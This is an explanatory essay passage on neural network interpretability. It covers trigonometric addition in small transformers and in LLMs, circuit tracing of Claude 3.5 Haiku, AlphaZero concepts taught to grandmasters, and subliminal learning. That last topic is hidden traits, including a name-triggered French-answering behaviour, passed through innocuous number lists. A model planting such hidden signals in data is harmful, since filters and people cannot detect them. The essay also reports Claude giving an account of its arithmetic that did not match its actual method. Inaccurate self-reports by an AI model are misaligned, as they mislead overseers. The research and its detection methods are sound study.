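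The network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by turning. It gives the number $a$ an angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

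A circle with seven positions is easier to check by hand. The sum 3 + 5 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. With $k=1$, the number 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and 5 has −0.22 and −0.97. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which is the position of 1. The calculation needs no separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same position.

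To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate $c$ by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other. It does this for several values of $k$ and adds up the scores. Here are the scores for 3 + 5 on the small circle:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ only | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
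| $k=1$ and $k=2$ added | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The second value of $k$ widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 positions and only $k=1$, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network uses five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues ran experiments that could have disproved this explanation, and the results supported it. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$.

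Nobody had trained this network to be readable or robust, so a single success like this counts against the training claim. But the network is tiny, and its task has an exact mathematical structure that an analyst can recognise. There is no such formula for "dog". A different method, the "Pizza" algorithm, better explains some other small transformers that do the same task, so the explanation of one network may be wrong for another. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a very different kind of model, an image generator that does modular addition with pictures.

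### Sums in larger language models

Larger language models, which nobody designed to do arithmetic, also seem to use circles to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models' activations for a number $a$ roughly follow a formula with nine terms. One term is $a$ itself, and the others are

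$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\ \text{and}\ \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\quad\text{for}\ T=2,\,5,\,10\ \text{and}\ 100.$$

The circle with $T=10$ represents a number's last digit, and the one with $T=2$ separates odd numbers from even ones. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations with ones for the correct number. The model's real activations raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34, and activations rebuilt from the helix's nine-term formula raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with equally many terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore preserves most of what the model needs for addition. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, a generic compression of the activations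 worked better. These models probably represent numbers with some further structure that the formula misses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the model turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, but they couldn't isolate the step that does this. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities. Other researchers have argued that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each in its own neurons, rather than with one algorithm. The helix for the answer also had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. So this account is much less complete than the one for the small transformer.

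In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Their method replaces parts of the model with a stand-in built from dictionary features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. It graphs which features influence which others on a single prompt, then removes the connections that contribute least to the output. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, the last digit narrows it to 95.

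When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding the columns and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible, but it didn't match the method Claude had used. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do addition by whatever method worked in training. The unfamiliar method was still easy to describe once someone had traced it. One sentence can describe both paths, and they resemble the helix, where a line represents the size of a number and a circle represents its last digit.

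The researchers estimated in their technical report that tracing gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging how much they had learned, and even the successful graphs covered only a small part of the model's computation. The other three-quarters might involve computations that nobody can read, or the method might have missed the relevant features or mixed them together. The estimate can't distinguish these cases, but it does mean the published examples are not typical.

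### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person, so its methods might depend on ideas that no person has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

The researchers represented a concept as a direction $v$ in one layer of AlphaZero's network, and looked for the sparsest direction that separates the line of play AlphaZero chooses from inferior ones. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and helped another program that hadn't already learned it. Each grandmaster first attempted chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based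 on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player was given 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. All four improved, though one of them by only a single puzzle. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. At least one concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material, didn't get across. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson missed it in another afterwards.

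The players learned from examples, which doesn't mean they could state the concept. Schut and colleagues put some of it into words. For example, they described one concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and provoking weaknesses to exploit later. A grandmaster who had solved none of four puzzles on this concept solved two of four after the lesson. But the description is broad enough to fit a lot of good chess, and nobody tested whether it would let someone predict when the direction $v$ is active. By the definition used here, the concept is learnable but only partly readable. This is close to what Olah meant by an "alien" abstraction, one that is useful but hard to understand.

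### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

The sceptics' best recent evidence is an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" more often than it had before the training. They called this effect *subliminal learning*.

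Other teams have reproduced the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers, while students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), training on 10,000 lists raised one model's rate of answering "wolf" from 8.9% to 50.4%, although a reader would see no connection between the lists and wolves.

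Cloud's team also gave a theoretical reason why such training could work. Suppose that a teacher gets its preference from a small change $\Delta$ to the weights it shares with the student. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

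$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The argument covers only a small step on the teacher's full output, while most experiments use many steps on sampled numbers. But it explains why the student's starting weights matter. A student with different weights has a different $J$, and the guarantee disappears.

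### When the preference transfers

In the original experiments, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. They trained thousands of students from small models whose training history they knew, and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The controls had learned from numbers written by a teacher with no added preference.

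| What teacher and student share (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the bottom row is far above chance. However, the strongest transfer between different models often came after the students had trained on numbers for so long that they got worse at ordinary language. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for text the students had written, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the signal there is less hidden.

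The effect can also be fragile. Most studies train the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. When they left out the standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen...", the student that had answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time. Their conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all of a small model's weights, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same with a variant of the method.

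### Finding out what the numbers carry

Researchers have learned a good deal about what these random-looking lists contain. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that particular numbers become entangled with particular animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* shows that transfer doesn't need such pairs, so entanglement can't be the whole explanation. Transfer depends on a small set of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, and leaving these positions out of training mostly stops it.

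Tang and colleagues tested how much the frequency of each number matters. They counted how often the biased teacher began its replies with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. So part of the signal can come simply from some numbers being slightly too common, though nobody has explained why those numbers are linked to dogs rather than elephants.

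The signal is easier to identify inside the model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the teacher's average activations with and without the instruction to love cats. The difference is a single direction, and adding it to a copy of the model that has not been trained on the numbers makes that copy favour cats. Training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, students picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

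The directions also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn to like those whose direction strongly changed the original model's answers (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, neither the direction nor the training had an effect.

Amjith and colleagues can identify the hidden topic without seeing the numbers. They work out which words the change in the student's weights makes more likely. With this method they identified the right topic for nearly every student, across 35 topics that included colours, art styles and household objects. They also mention another team's method, which recovers the teacher's preference from the training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

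Students often pick up mainly the topic of a teacher's preference, not whether the teacher likes or hates it. Students of a teacher that *hated* cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. The feeling did carry over in other cases. For example, students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely chose it as their favourite colour.

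The single-direction account works less well for more complicated behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student model on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A single direction optimised for the task matched the student on inputs within the training range, but outside that range it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student. The student had therefore learned something that one direction doesn't capture, and nobody has described what it was.

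### Hidden numbers and relabelled photographs

Subliminal learning resembles the 2019 experiment in which networks learned to recognise cats from imperceptibly altered pictures of dogs. In both cases, training on data that looks irrelevant or wrong produces a specific change in the model, and people can't filter out the cause by inspecting the data.

The two signals differ in which models can learn from them. In 2019, several network designs trained from scratch learned to recognise real cats from one network's perturbations, so the perturbations probably contained evidence about cats (unless shared interference explains the result). In subliminal learning, a list of numbers contains evidence about the model that wrote it rather than about owls, and a model with the same weights is much better placed to use that evidence. Subliminal learning therefore suggests that a network's internal arrangement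 can link things that have no connection outside it, but it is poor evidence that the world is full of predictive patterns that people can't see.

The superposition account would also predict this. If "owl" and certain numbers have overlapping directions in the teacher, a student that starts with the same weights has the same overlaps. Models trained separately on similar text might develop some of the same overlaps, which would fit the weak transfer that Tang and colleagues found between such models. None of these studies measured the overlaps, so this explanation is a guess.

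Researchers can sometimes explain methods and signals that are unfamiliar to people, so the sceptics' unargued assumption that they would stay unreadable fails as a general rule. Nobody would think of adding by rotation, yet researchers have explained almost completely how a network does it. Nobody can see a cat in a list of numbers, but researchers can usually identify that signal from the weights of the student model trained on the list. Unfamiliar methods have been easiest to explain when they matched mathematics that people already knew, and researchers have identified hidden signals when they involved one topic and one direction.

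Researchers have not yet explained hidden signals that carry a condition or a skill. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. A method would have to recover both the condition and the language to explain that student. The methods that name a hidden topic have been tested on topics such as cats and crimson. A list of words such as "French" and "Marie" wouldn't be enough to show when the behaviour appears.
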